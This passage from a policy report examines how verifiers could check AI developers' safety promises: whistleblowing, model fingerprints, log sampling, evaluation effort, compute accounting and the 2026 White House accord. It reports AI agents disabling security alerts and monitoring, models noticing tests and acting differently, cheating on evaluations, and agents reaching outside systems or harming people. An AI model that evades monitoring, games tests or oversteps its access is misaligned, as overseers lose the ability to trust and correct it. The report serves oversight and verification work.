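Precise questions also make it harder to give a token answer. A separate subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines "OpenAI" to include its affiliates, officers and employees, and defines the "July 2026 Intrusion" by reference to the company's published account and everything related to it. OpenAI therefore can't answer for just one subsidiary or choose a narrower version of events. The Next Web notes that the subpoena also cites web pages as they stood on particular dates, a precaution lawyers take when they expect a page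 to change.

The California suit may lead other developers to conclude that it is safer to publish less, because it draws on reports that OpenAI published voluntarily. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Ignoring such admissions would be worse, because a company could then excuse any failure by announcing it. A sensible middle course is to reduce the penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly and in full, and to reserve the heaviest penalties for those it conceals.

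### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a request for documents misses. If a company leaves a safety test off its list, no sample drawn from that list can include the test, but the person who was told to skip it knows. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful when a company's daily practice differs from its published framework, where token compliance is hardest to see from outside.

How useful they are depends on how many people know and how safe they feel. If *n* employees know of a violation and each independently reports it with probability *r*, the chance that the verifier hears of it is

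1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

| Employees who know | Each has a 5% chance of reporting | Each has a 1% chance of reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

These figures are invented, and real employees influence one another, but the figures show why protection from retaliation matters. They also show the limits of relying on staff, because a company can keep a secret far more easily among three people than among 100.

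SB 53 protects California employees who assess or manage risk when they report company activities that they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which makes complaints harder to suppress.

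Other California employees have narrower protection, which covers reports of a suspected violation of law. SB 53 now makes it a violation for a company to break its own framework, so an engineer who learns that colleagues skipped a promised test is protected in reporting it. If the framework promised only to "consider" testing, the engineer has much weaker grounds for reporting a violation. Such vague wording can also weaken an inspector's case.

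The EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, and since August 2026 employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise not to retaliate and to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. The AI Office also takes complaints from businesses that build products on another company's model. These businesses can tell when the documentation they receive is incomplete or wrong, though they rarely see how the developer tested the model.

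A tip can be wrong because an employee may exaggerate out of resentment or may not know that another team ran the test they think is missing. A verifier should therefore treat a tip as a reason to ask for particular records, not as proof. Officials can also deter people from reporting concerns. Alabama's subpoena asks OpenAI to name everyone who raised a safety concern. The list would help investigators find good witnesses, but it would also put the names of people who spoke up in confidence into a legal file, which may discourage their colleagues from speaking up. Alabama could instead have asked the company for the concerns with the names removed, and invited the people who raised them to come forward.

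## Technical checks inside an AI developer

The European Commission can demand as much access to a model as the developer's own staff have, but an inspector still has to decide what to check. Four questions cover much of what safety frameworks promise: whether the model in use is the one the company tested, whether the promised safeguard is running, whether the risk evaluation was a serious attempt to find danger, and whether the computing records account for every large training run.

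### Is the tested model the one in use?

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model and entered a version of it on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the entry came second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the released model lacked the entry's expressive, emoji-filled style. Meta had submitted a variant tuned to please human voters. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, later added the released version. TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that gives its rank as 32nd.

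It is unclear whether Meta broke a rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled the entry "experimental". LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Yann LeCun later said, while leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. He also said he had had almost no involvement with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so his account may be second-hand.

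*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Meta's competitor Cohere, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many variants inflates the score even without any tuning. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A verifier should therefore ask for the results of every variant. The paper recommends that leaderboards publish them all permanently.

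The most direct way to show that two models are the same is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single one of a model's billions of weights produces a different code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey of ways to check treaties between governments, describe the procedure:

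1. During the test, the evaluator records the fingerprint of the weights and of the code that runs the model.
2. When the model is in use, the chips running it calculate the fingerprint again and sign it with a secret key held in the hardware.
3. The verifier compares the two.

The second step needs attested hardware, meaning chips with a protected area that can prove which code it is running. Without this, the verifier must trust the company about which file the chips loaded. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method was one to four years from being ready. NVIDIA's version then worked on only one chip at a time, while large models need many. Scher and Thiergart's estimates assume that a national government is willing to spend billions on cheating, so a method may be good enough to check a company sooner than they estimate. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same kind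 of hardware to run safety tests without exposing either the model or the test questions, but everyone must still trust the hardware's maker.

A fingerprint also changes when a company fixes a harmless bug, and developers often modify a model between outside testing and release. Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-evident version history, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few changes. The fingerprint should cover the standing instructions, settings and filters as well as the weights. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that a model can keep its name while its configuration drifts from the one evaluators examined.

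A verifier without inside access can compare the public service's answers with those it saved during the test, but text alone is weak evidence. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that software trained to recognise models by their writing could not tell a model from a compressed copy of it, although earlier work had distinguished different models about 98% of the time. Newer methods choose their questions more carefully. *KBF* (2026) reports detecting all 155 model substitutions it tested across 16 commercial services, with no false alarms in 16 controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested the harder case in which only 10% of requests go to a different model. With 200 queries, it detected this between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, and raised false alarms in at most 7% of checks. None of these methods can check a model that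 a company uses only internally.

### Is the promised safeguard running?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors all internal deployments in which a model can use tools, such as programs that run code. The word "all" makes the claim easy to check, because one such deployment without monitoring would disprove it.

The verifier can start with a random sample of logs. The sample should come from records that the monitoring team does not keep, such as the schedule that allocates computing time, because sessions the monitor missed will not appear in its own log. Under the sampling rule that nuclear inspectors use, the verifier needs about 230 sessions for a 90% chance of finding a gap that affects one session in 100. For each session, the verifier checks whether the monitor examined it, whether the monitor raised an alert, and how staff responded.

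A safeguard can stop working without anyone deciding to stop it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an incident inside OpenAI in which an agent switched off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it interpreted the instruction as covering the alerts. An auditor who only read the monitoring policy or asked a manager whether monitoring was on would not have discovered this.

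To test safeguards on a public product, the verifier can write harmless requests that the safeguards ought to stop, send them from accounts that look like any customer's, and count how many get through. Suppose the company says that its filter stops 95% of such requests, but the filter stops only 85 of the verifier's 100. If the 95% figure applied to these requests, a result that low would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tests, so either the filter is not working as described or the verifier's requests differ from the company's. The verifier can then ask for the company's logs of those 100 requests and check whether any are missing. Senior managers should agree to such tests in advance, so that nobody mistakes the verifier for an attacker, but they should not know the dates or the accounts.

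Verifiers can use staff interviews to check promises that are too vague for a technical test. Scher and Thiergart rate interviews and whistleblower programmes among the most useful methods available now, because they need no new technology and apply to almost any claim. Staff can rehearse answers to general questions, so the verifier might ask the engineer on duty to describe the last alert and what happened next, ask a colleague the same question separately, and compare both accounts with the log. As in Iraq, interviews are much less useful if an official is in the room.

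A safeguard can run all the time and still catch very little. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before release and found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected. Complete logs are therefore not enough to show that monitoring works, and the verifier should repeat its test cases with each new model.

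### Was the risk evaluation a serious attempt?

A dangerous model can get a low score on a danger test if the testers had too little time, poor tools or too little computing power. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in one attempt out of ten. A tester who allows one attempt will probably see it fail. With ten attempts the chance of at least one success is 65%, and with 50 it is over 99%. The verifier should ask how the score changed as the testers used more time and computing power. If it was still rising steeply when they stopped, the model can probably do more than they reported.

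Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies declare before training who will evaluate the model, with what resources and for how many weeks. The verifier can later compare this plan with what happened. A company that promised six weeks and gave two would have to explain why. Without a declared plan, it could claim that it had intended whatever amount of testing it did.

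*Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an example of limited testing from Anthropic's published report on Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, an evaluation company, received an early version of the model on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often stated that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial further experiments. Anthropic included this caveat in its report. Without it, a statement that outside experts found nothing egregious would have been true but misleading.

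Outside experts should also be able to repeat the work. They can first rerun some of the company's tests with the same settings. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the company's report is unreliable. They can then test the system with their own tools and a larger budget. A much higher score suggests that the company did not try hard enough, but it may also mean that methods have improved since, so the fair comparison is with the best methods known when the company ran its tests. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to prove that a test has revealed everything a sufficiently advanced system can do.

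The repeat team needs complete transcripts because a score can also be too high. A model may appear to have solved a difficult task when it actually exploited a flaw in the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests.

Recent models often recognise tests, which weakens the results, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). One answer is to compare behaviour in tests and in real use, as Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days. Infobae describes a study in which OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six models, with a test of whether a model respects warnings. The models said they were in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and in 5% to 23% of similar cases from real use. Surprisingly, they respected warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in the test.

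Models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have affected their success. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly, but only 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and there were only six models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better in the test still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for ranking models, but a verifier who took its failure rate as the rate in real use would have been badly wrong.

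Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It therefore joins others in calling for evaluators who work inside the company. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had also asked for access to models' internal workings, partly to detect models that recognise a test without saying so. Apollo would gain business from both proposals, but its point about timing holds for any test run only before release.

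### Do the computing records account for every large training run?

A developer can't train a frontier model without a great many specialised chips. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a company shows that its chips were so busy with declared work that they had no time for an undeclared training run. If *U* is the number of chip-hours that nobody has verified, *r* the number of calculations a chip does in an hour, and *T* the size of run that the verifier is worried about, the condition is

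*U* × *r* < *T*.

The table shows invented accounts for a company with 100,000 chips over 90 days.

| Use | Chip-hours | How the verifier checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a declared model | 120 million | Repeats parts of the training |
| Serving customers | 70 million | Compares with traffic and billing records |
| Small experiments | 15 million | Samples job records and interviews staff |
| Repairs and idle time | 6 million | Compares with power readings |
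| Unexplained | 5 million | |
| Total | 216 million | |

If each chip does 1.4 × 10^18 useful calculations an hour, the unexplained time is enough for a run of 7 × 10^24 calculations, below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for the most powerful models. But if the verifier can't confirm the small experiments, the unverified time rises to 20 million chip-hours, enough for a run almost three times that threshold.

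The total is only as reliable as the chip inventory. Inspectors can count chips in person, check their serial numbers against a register and use cameras to make sure none leave. They also have to include chips the company rents, which may be in another country. An inventory misses undeclared chips, and undeclared weapons were the same problem in Syria's chemical disarmament. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

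Electricity use provides a separate check. If each of the 100,000 chips uses at most 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site should never draw more than 140 megawatts. A reading of 170 megawatts would leave 30 megawatts unexplained, enough to run about 21,000 more chips. Power use alone does not reliably distinguish training from serving customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an inspector with temporary access to the code watch the company run approved work and record the pattern of power and network use. If later readings departed from this pattern, the inspector would look at the code again.

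The verifier can confirm a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. The company saves copies of the model during training, along with the data and settings. In a data centre that both sides trust, the verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the training steps that followed and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. If the last copy has the same fingerprint as the model in use, the verifier also knows which run produced that model.

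The verifier can also check the company's plans against one another. Belfield wants companies to declare the dates, computing budget and location of a large run before it starts. If a company declared a run of 3 × 10^25 calculations but reserved 50,000 chips for 60 days, the verifier should ask about the difference. Those chips could do about 10^26 calculations in that time, which is the threshold in California's law.

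Discrepancies can have legitimate causes. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 calculations in theory may use 1.5 × 10^25. A verifier who demanded an exact match would accuse honest companies.

Scher and Thiergart rated how practical each method was in November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Time until ready |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under a year |
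| Counting chips in person | High | Under a year |
| Comparing power and network use with an approved pattern | High | Under two years |
| Adding up declared and verified work | Medium | Under a year |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Medium | One to five years |

Even perfect accounts of computing use would miss some risks. Better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, so a fixed computing threshold covers a smaller share of them each year. Danger can also come from how a company modifies or uses a model after the large training run.

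### Trade secrets, security and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about these checks, because a verifier who reads code, logs and training records sees some of their most valuable information and their customers' private conversations. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues consider such concerns manageable because the leading American and Chinese companies probably already know most of one another's general technical measures. But they are arguing for publishing general information, with an exception for some breakthroughs, so their argument does little to justify letting outsiders see weights or code.

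A better answer is on-site access, where the verifier reads the records on the company's own machines and takes away only its conclusions. The company can check the conclusions for trade secrets before publication, but should not be able to change them.

Another answer is a limited-disclosure proof, which lets a company prove one statement, such as that a particular model produced a particular answer, while keeping the model secret. Cai and colleagues noted in 2025 that such proofs took much extra computing for large models. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reports a method that adds little extra computing. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) describes a method in which a trusted auditor holds secret verification material and checks a model's identity from what users can see. These methods are best suited to checking which model a company is running.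 A proof might show that a model scored 40% on a test, but not that the test was hard enough or that the testers made a real effort.

Besides the risk of model theft, outside testing carries the risk that verifiers will cause harm themselves. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and resumed most of its work by October. Developers' own tests have gone wrong in similar ways, so the incident is a reason to set the same security rules for everyone who runs dangerous tests, rather than to exclude outsiders.

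The cost varies greatly between methods. Belfield points out that companies already hold the information he wants them to declare, and that writing it down costs a small fraction of what training costs. Sending 200 queries to a public service is cheap, and a few specialists could sample logs and interview staff within weeks. Repeating 1% of a $500 million training run would cost about $5 million. A verifier can limit costs by starting with the cheap checks and repeating training only when the records disagree or the stakes are very high.

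A company whose only concern is secrecy should be able to accept at least one of these arrangements. If it refuses on-site visits, attested hardware and even an auditor it has vetted, the verifier has reason to suspect that the company is worried about what the records contain.

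## The White House accord of 2026 and its dated tasks

External auditors may soon be able to make some of these checks at six American companies, which have promised to hire them by 31 December 2026. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's new term for AI. The accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it in September, but they accepted some in December.

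### What the companies signed

Trump signed the accord on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

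The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four commitments. Each company is to:

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
2. empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
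3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls work
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all this, receive the auditors' reports and see that problems are fixed

The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties. It also doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS, a financial news site. The main risk of token compliance is therefore bad publicity, and a company that can keep a bad audit private avoids much of it.

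The companies did make a promise in the accord, which states that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. Critics have nonetheless focused on the word "should", which AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, finds throughout the 308-word text. The word "robust" is vaguer, because nobody has defined how good the controls must be.

The companies also helped write their own tasks. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traces the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft and that Huang and administration officials helped shape it. Stan also reports that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon came to the lunch but their companies did not sign. Companies that draft their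 own tasks are likely to pick ones they can complete. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to.

### The dates added in December

On 3 December the six companies met the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Semafor reported the resulting deadlines that day, and the White House published them that evening, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The wording in the table comes mainly from a Reuters report carried by CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

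| Commitment in September | Task in December | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and problems are fixed | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Work with an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses the controls | Hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Run robust internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
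| Run robust internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Designate an independent board committee to oversee the work | Aim to have the committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The dates are an improvement on the White House commitments of 2023, which had none. But each task is only a first step towards the corresponding September commitment. A company could complete all five tasks without having any new controls in operation, because the dated tasks on controls require only a plan and a set of standards. It would still have to meet the September commitments, but it could report that it had completed every dated task.

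The order is also slightly odd, because the auditors arrive a month before the standards are due. A company that wanted help could use that month to have its auditor criticise a draft, while another could give its auditor nothing to check.

### The least that would satisfy each task

The next table is this report's own analysis, not the White House's or the companies'. For each task, it gives the least a company could do to satisfy the wording, which is not a prediction of what any company will do. The last column suggests when to check again, allowing time for a company that takes the task seriously to have something to show.

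| Task | Cheapest act that fits the words | Evidence of substance | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Rename an existing safety group | The team can see unreleased models and internal agents, and has records of faults it found and had repaired | 31 March 2027 |
| External auditor | Sign a small contract to test one public chatbot | The contract covers internal models and the controls themselves, gives a date for findings and protects the auditor from dismissal over a bad report | 31 January for the contract, 30 April for the first findings |
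| Roadmap | Publish a list of existing controls, with the difficult ones due "in 2027 and beyond" | Each new control has a scope, a date and a test, and at least one hard control comes early | When the first step falls due, and no later than 31 March |
| Minimum standards | Write down what the company already does | Each standard has a pass mark, and the company has tested its current systems against it | 30 April |
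| Board committee | Hold a half-hour meeting at which managers show slides, or merely try to arrange one | The minutes show that the committee questioned the auditor without executives present and set dates for repairs | 31 May, after the first audit findings |

Forming a team may change only the organisation chart, because large developers already employ safety staff. The September wording, "empower", gives a better test. A verifier could ask for the last three times the team found a control that was not working, and when each was repaired. If the team has no such cases after three months, either the controls are excellent or the team is not looking hard for failures. To find out which, the verifier can get senior managers' permission to switch off the monitor on one harmless internal agent and time how long the team takes to notice.

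Some companies may already have completed the auditor task. Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised to use independent evaluators before September, as Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports for Bloomberg. Counting an existing contract is not token compliance if the work covers what the accord describes, and paying a second firm to repeat it would waste scarce specialists. The contract has to cover the right subject, though. A test of whether a chatbot helps with dangerous chemistry gives no information about whether the company would notice an agent breaking into someone else's computers. Even a well-drafted contract has limits, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

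Of the five tasks, only the roadmap has to be announced, so outsiders can judge it on 1 January. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the White House's full sentence, under which the controls are to monitor models in areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity and stop them from accessing systems "in unexpected ways". A reader can go through a roadmap and cross out every control the company already claimed to have. OpenAI, for example, would add nothing by promising again to monitor internal deployments in which a model can use tools. Saving a copy of the first version is also worthwhile, since a company that falls behind may quietly publish a second one with later dates.

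The fourth task is weak because its standards are "minimum" and "internal", so each company could set them at whatever level it has already reached. A verifier should insist that the standards include a number that a company could miss, such as "the monitor examines 99% of sessions in which an agent can reach the internet, and staff respond to serious alerts within an hour". No company could fail a standard like "We monitor our agents appropriately". The verifier should not insist that a company fail its own standard at first, because a careful developer might pass a demanding one. Comparing the six sets of standards would also help. If five companies set a time limit for responding to alerts and one doesn't, someone can ask why. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they could make this comparison themselves, but they don't have to publish it.

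The board task is the weakest because the companies only "will aim" to complete it. A company whose committee never meets could claim that it tried. A committee that does meet in January will probably have no audit findings to read and have to rely on managers and the internal team. The later meeting matters more because the auditor should have found something by then, and the committee can ask whether the company fixed it. The accord also has no equivalent of Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement, which requires Zuckerberg to sign certifications backed by personal penalties.

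The tasks are so easy that completing them says little about whether a company is serious, though missing one would be more informative. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 30% of companies are token performers, and that 98% of serious companies and 90% of token performers complete all five tasks on time. The probability that a company is a token performer then falls from 30% to 28% if it completes them all, and rises to 68% if it misses one. But a serious company might miss a date because negotiations with a good auditor took longer than expected, so a verifier should ask for the reason before concluding anything.

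### An audit with no end date

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Once a company has signed a contract, it can truthfully say for months that an external audit is under way.

Suppose an auditor needs four sets of records and takes two weeks to review each. If the company supplies every set immediately, the auditor finishes eight weeks after 31 December, at the end of February. If the company takes six weeks to find each set, and starts looking for the next only after the auditor has finished the last, the work takes 32 weeks and ends in mid-August. The company meets its December deadline in both cases. If it releases a new model every two months, it will have released three by mid-August, while the auditor is still working on the old one.

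The company could also limit the audit to one product, replace the auditor halfway through and start again, or receive a bad report and never mention it. Since nobody has to publish the results, an outsider can't tell a slow audit from a finished one that went badly.

The first written findings can have a due date even if the audit as a whole does not. A fixed completion date would favour superficial audits, because thorough ones take longer. The December wording also refers to an auditor who will "monitor" safety, which suggests continuing work with no natural end. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a limited audit takes between a few weeks and a few months, so 30 April would be a reasonable date for the first findings from an auditor hired in December. More thorough work could continue after that, with an update every six months. The auditor, rather than the company, should announce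 when each report is finished, even if the contents stay confidential. Outsiders would then know whether a report existed, and could ask the company what it had done in response.

### The case for self-policing, and the case against it

The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, calls the accord an innovative approach that lets both sides adapt as AI changes. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and an audit may reveal a flaw before it harms anyone. If something goes wrong, the audit record could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident.

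Another advantage of the accord is speed, since a law would probably have taken much longer. The companies signed within about a week of Zuckerberg's conversation at the state dinner, accepted dates 65 days later, and are due to have auditors three months after signing. Zuckerberg described the accord as a start, not as the only thing the industry would ever do.

Defenders of the accord respond to its lack of penalties by pointing to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. Breaking a public promise may count as deception. The threat is real, but how much it deters a company depends on what the company has claimed. Suppose a company has signed a two-week contract to test one chatbot. If it announces that it "has hired an external auditor", the statement is true, and the FTC would have to argue that it gave a misleading impression. If it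 announces that an independent auditor is checking all its models, the statement is false and the case is much easier. The FTC's power therefore works well against false claims but poorly against token compliance that a company describes accurately. It also gives companies a reason to say as little as possible. Officials could reduce this problem by asking all six companies the same specific questions and publishing the answers.

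A case could also take years. Facebook's penalty came seven years after the order it was accused of breaking, and the accord is not even an order.

The FTC's willingness to act is also uncertain. According to DiResta in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, a consumer protection lawyer's podcast, the administration used its 2025 AI plan to tell the agency to review earlier cases that might unduly burden AI innovation. The agency set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing company, but has continued to pursue deceptive claims about AI products. In late September 2026 it disclosed an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel testimony from executives and the production of documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

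Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, told ABC News that self-regulation by big technology companies had been "a proven failure" (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). In a fuller text of the interview, published by Formosa Deportiva (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses constitution signed by AI leaders to self-police*), she also doubted the new investigation, because the agency's current chairman has said that Trump alone decides what it does. She wants Congress to legislate, as it did for railways, medicines and nuclear power.

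Other critics object to the content. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. AI Central argues that all six companies gave up nothing because they already had the four layers. It adds that if Congress later turns the accord into law, the companies will have written rules that smaller competitors find expensive to follow. The first claim is probably overstated, since the Associated Press found only that some of the steps were already under way. If it is right, though, the companies had completed most of the December tasks before they signed, which makes those tasks even less informative than they look.

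Cato also objects that nobody has said which agency decides whether controls are "robust", what sanctions are possible, or whether a clean audit protects a company from prosecution. It worries that this vagueness lets officials punish companies arbitrarily, while Khan worries that officials won't punish them at all. Clear completion tests would help with both problems, because a company could show that it had passed and officials would find it harder to ignore a failure.

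Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened without the accord. If Congress was not going to act soon anyway, dated promises are better than undated ones. If the accord gives Congress a reason to wait, the industry as a whole may gain time by completing a few easy tasks. The text allows for either, since it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the steps into law. Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

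In the meantime, California's law could give the promises some force, because it would legally bind a large developer to carry out the accord's tasks if the developer wrote them into its published safety framework. A company that intends to keep its promises would lose little by adding them.

### What officials have said about checking for themselves

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said in a television interview on 12 October that officials were "not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to report that they had done the work. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, the task force was considering how the government could verify safety claims independently. Kupor suggested that auditors might report to company boards while officials could still check compliance and take enforcement action, using existing product liability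 and corporate responsibility laws.

The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton, a former chair of America's financial markets regulator, has compared the work ahead to finance, where regulators developed risk models with the industry.

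These statements describe intentions. In early October, as El Cronista noted, nothing published gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, and the commitments were still voluntary after the December meeting. Officials would also need people able to check compliance. Eastland reports that the administration had long distrusted the groups best able to evaluate AI models because of their perceived ideology, and that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Some of the likely evaluators have since met the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own AI testing unit. The FTC may provide another route. According to AI Central, it plans to question both the companies and METR, which examined several of the recent incidents, so it could compare their accounts.

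The task force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report is therefore due in the first half of February 2027, just after the last of the five dates, and would be a convenient place for the task force to show what it intends. Six companies with five tasks each make 30 results, which would fit on one page. For each result, the task force could publish one of four statuses: "not done", "announced", "in practice" or "tested by someone else". In February most accurate entries would probably be "announced", and a second edition in June would show which companies had progressed.
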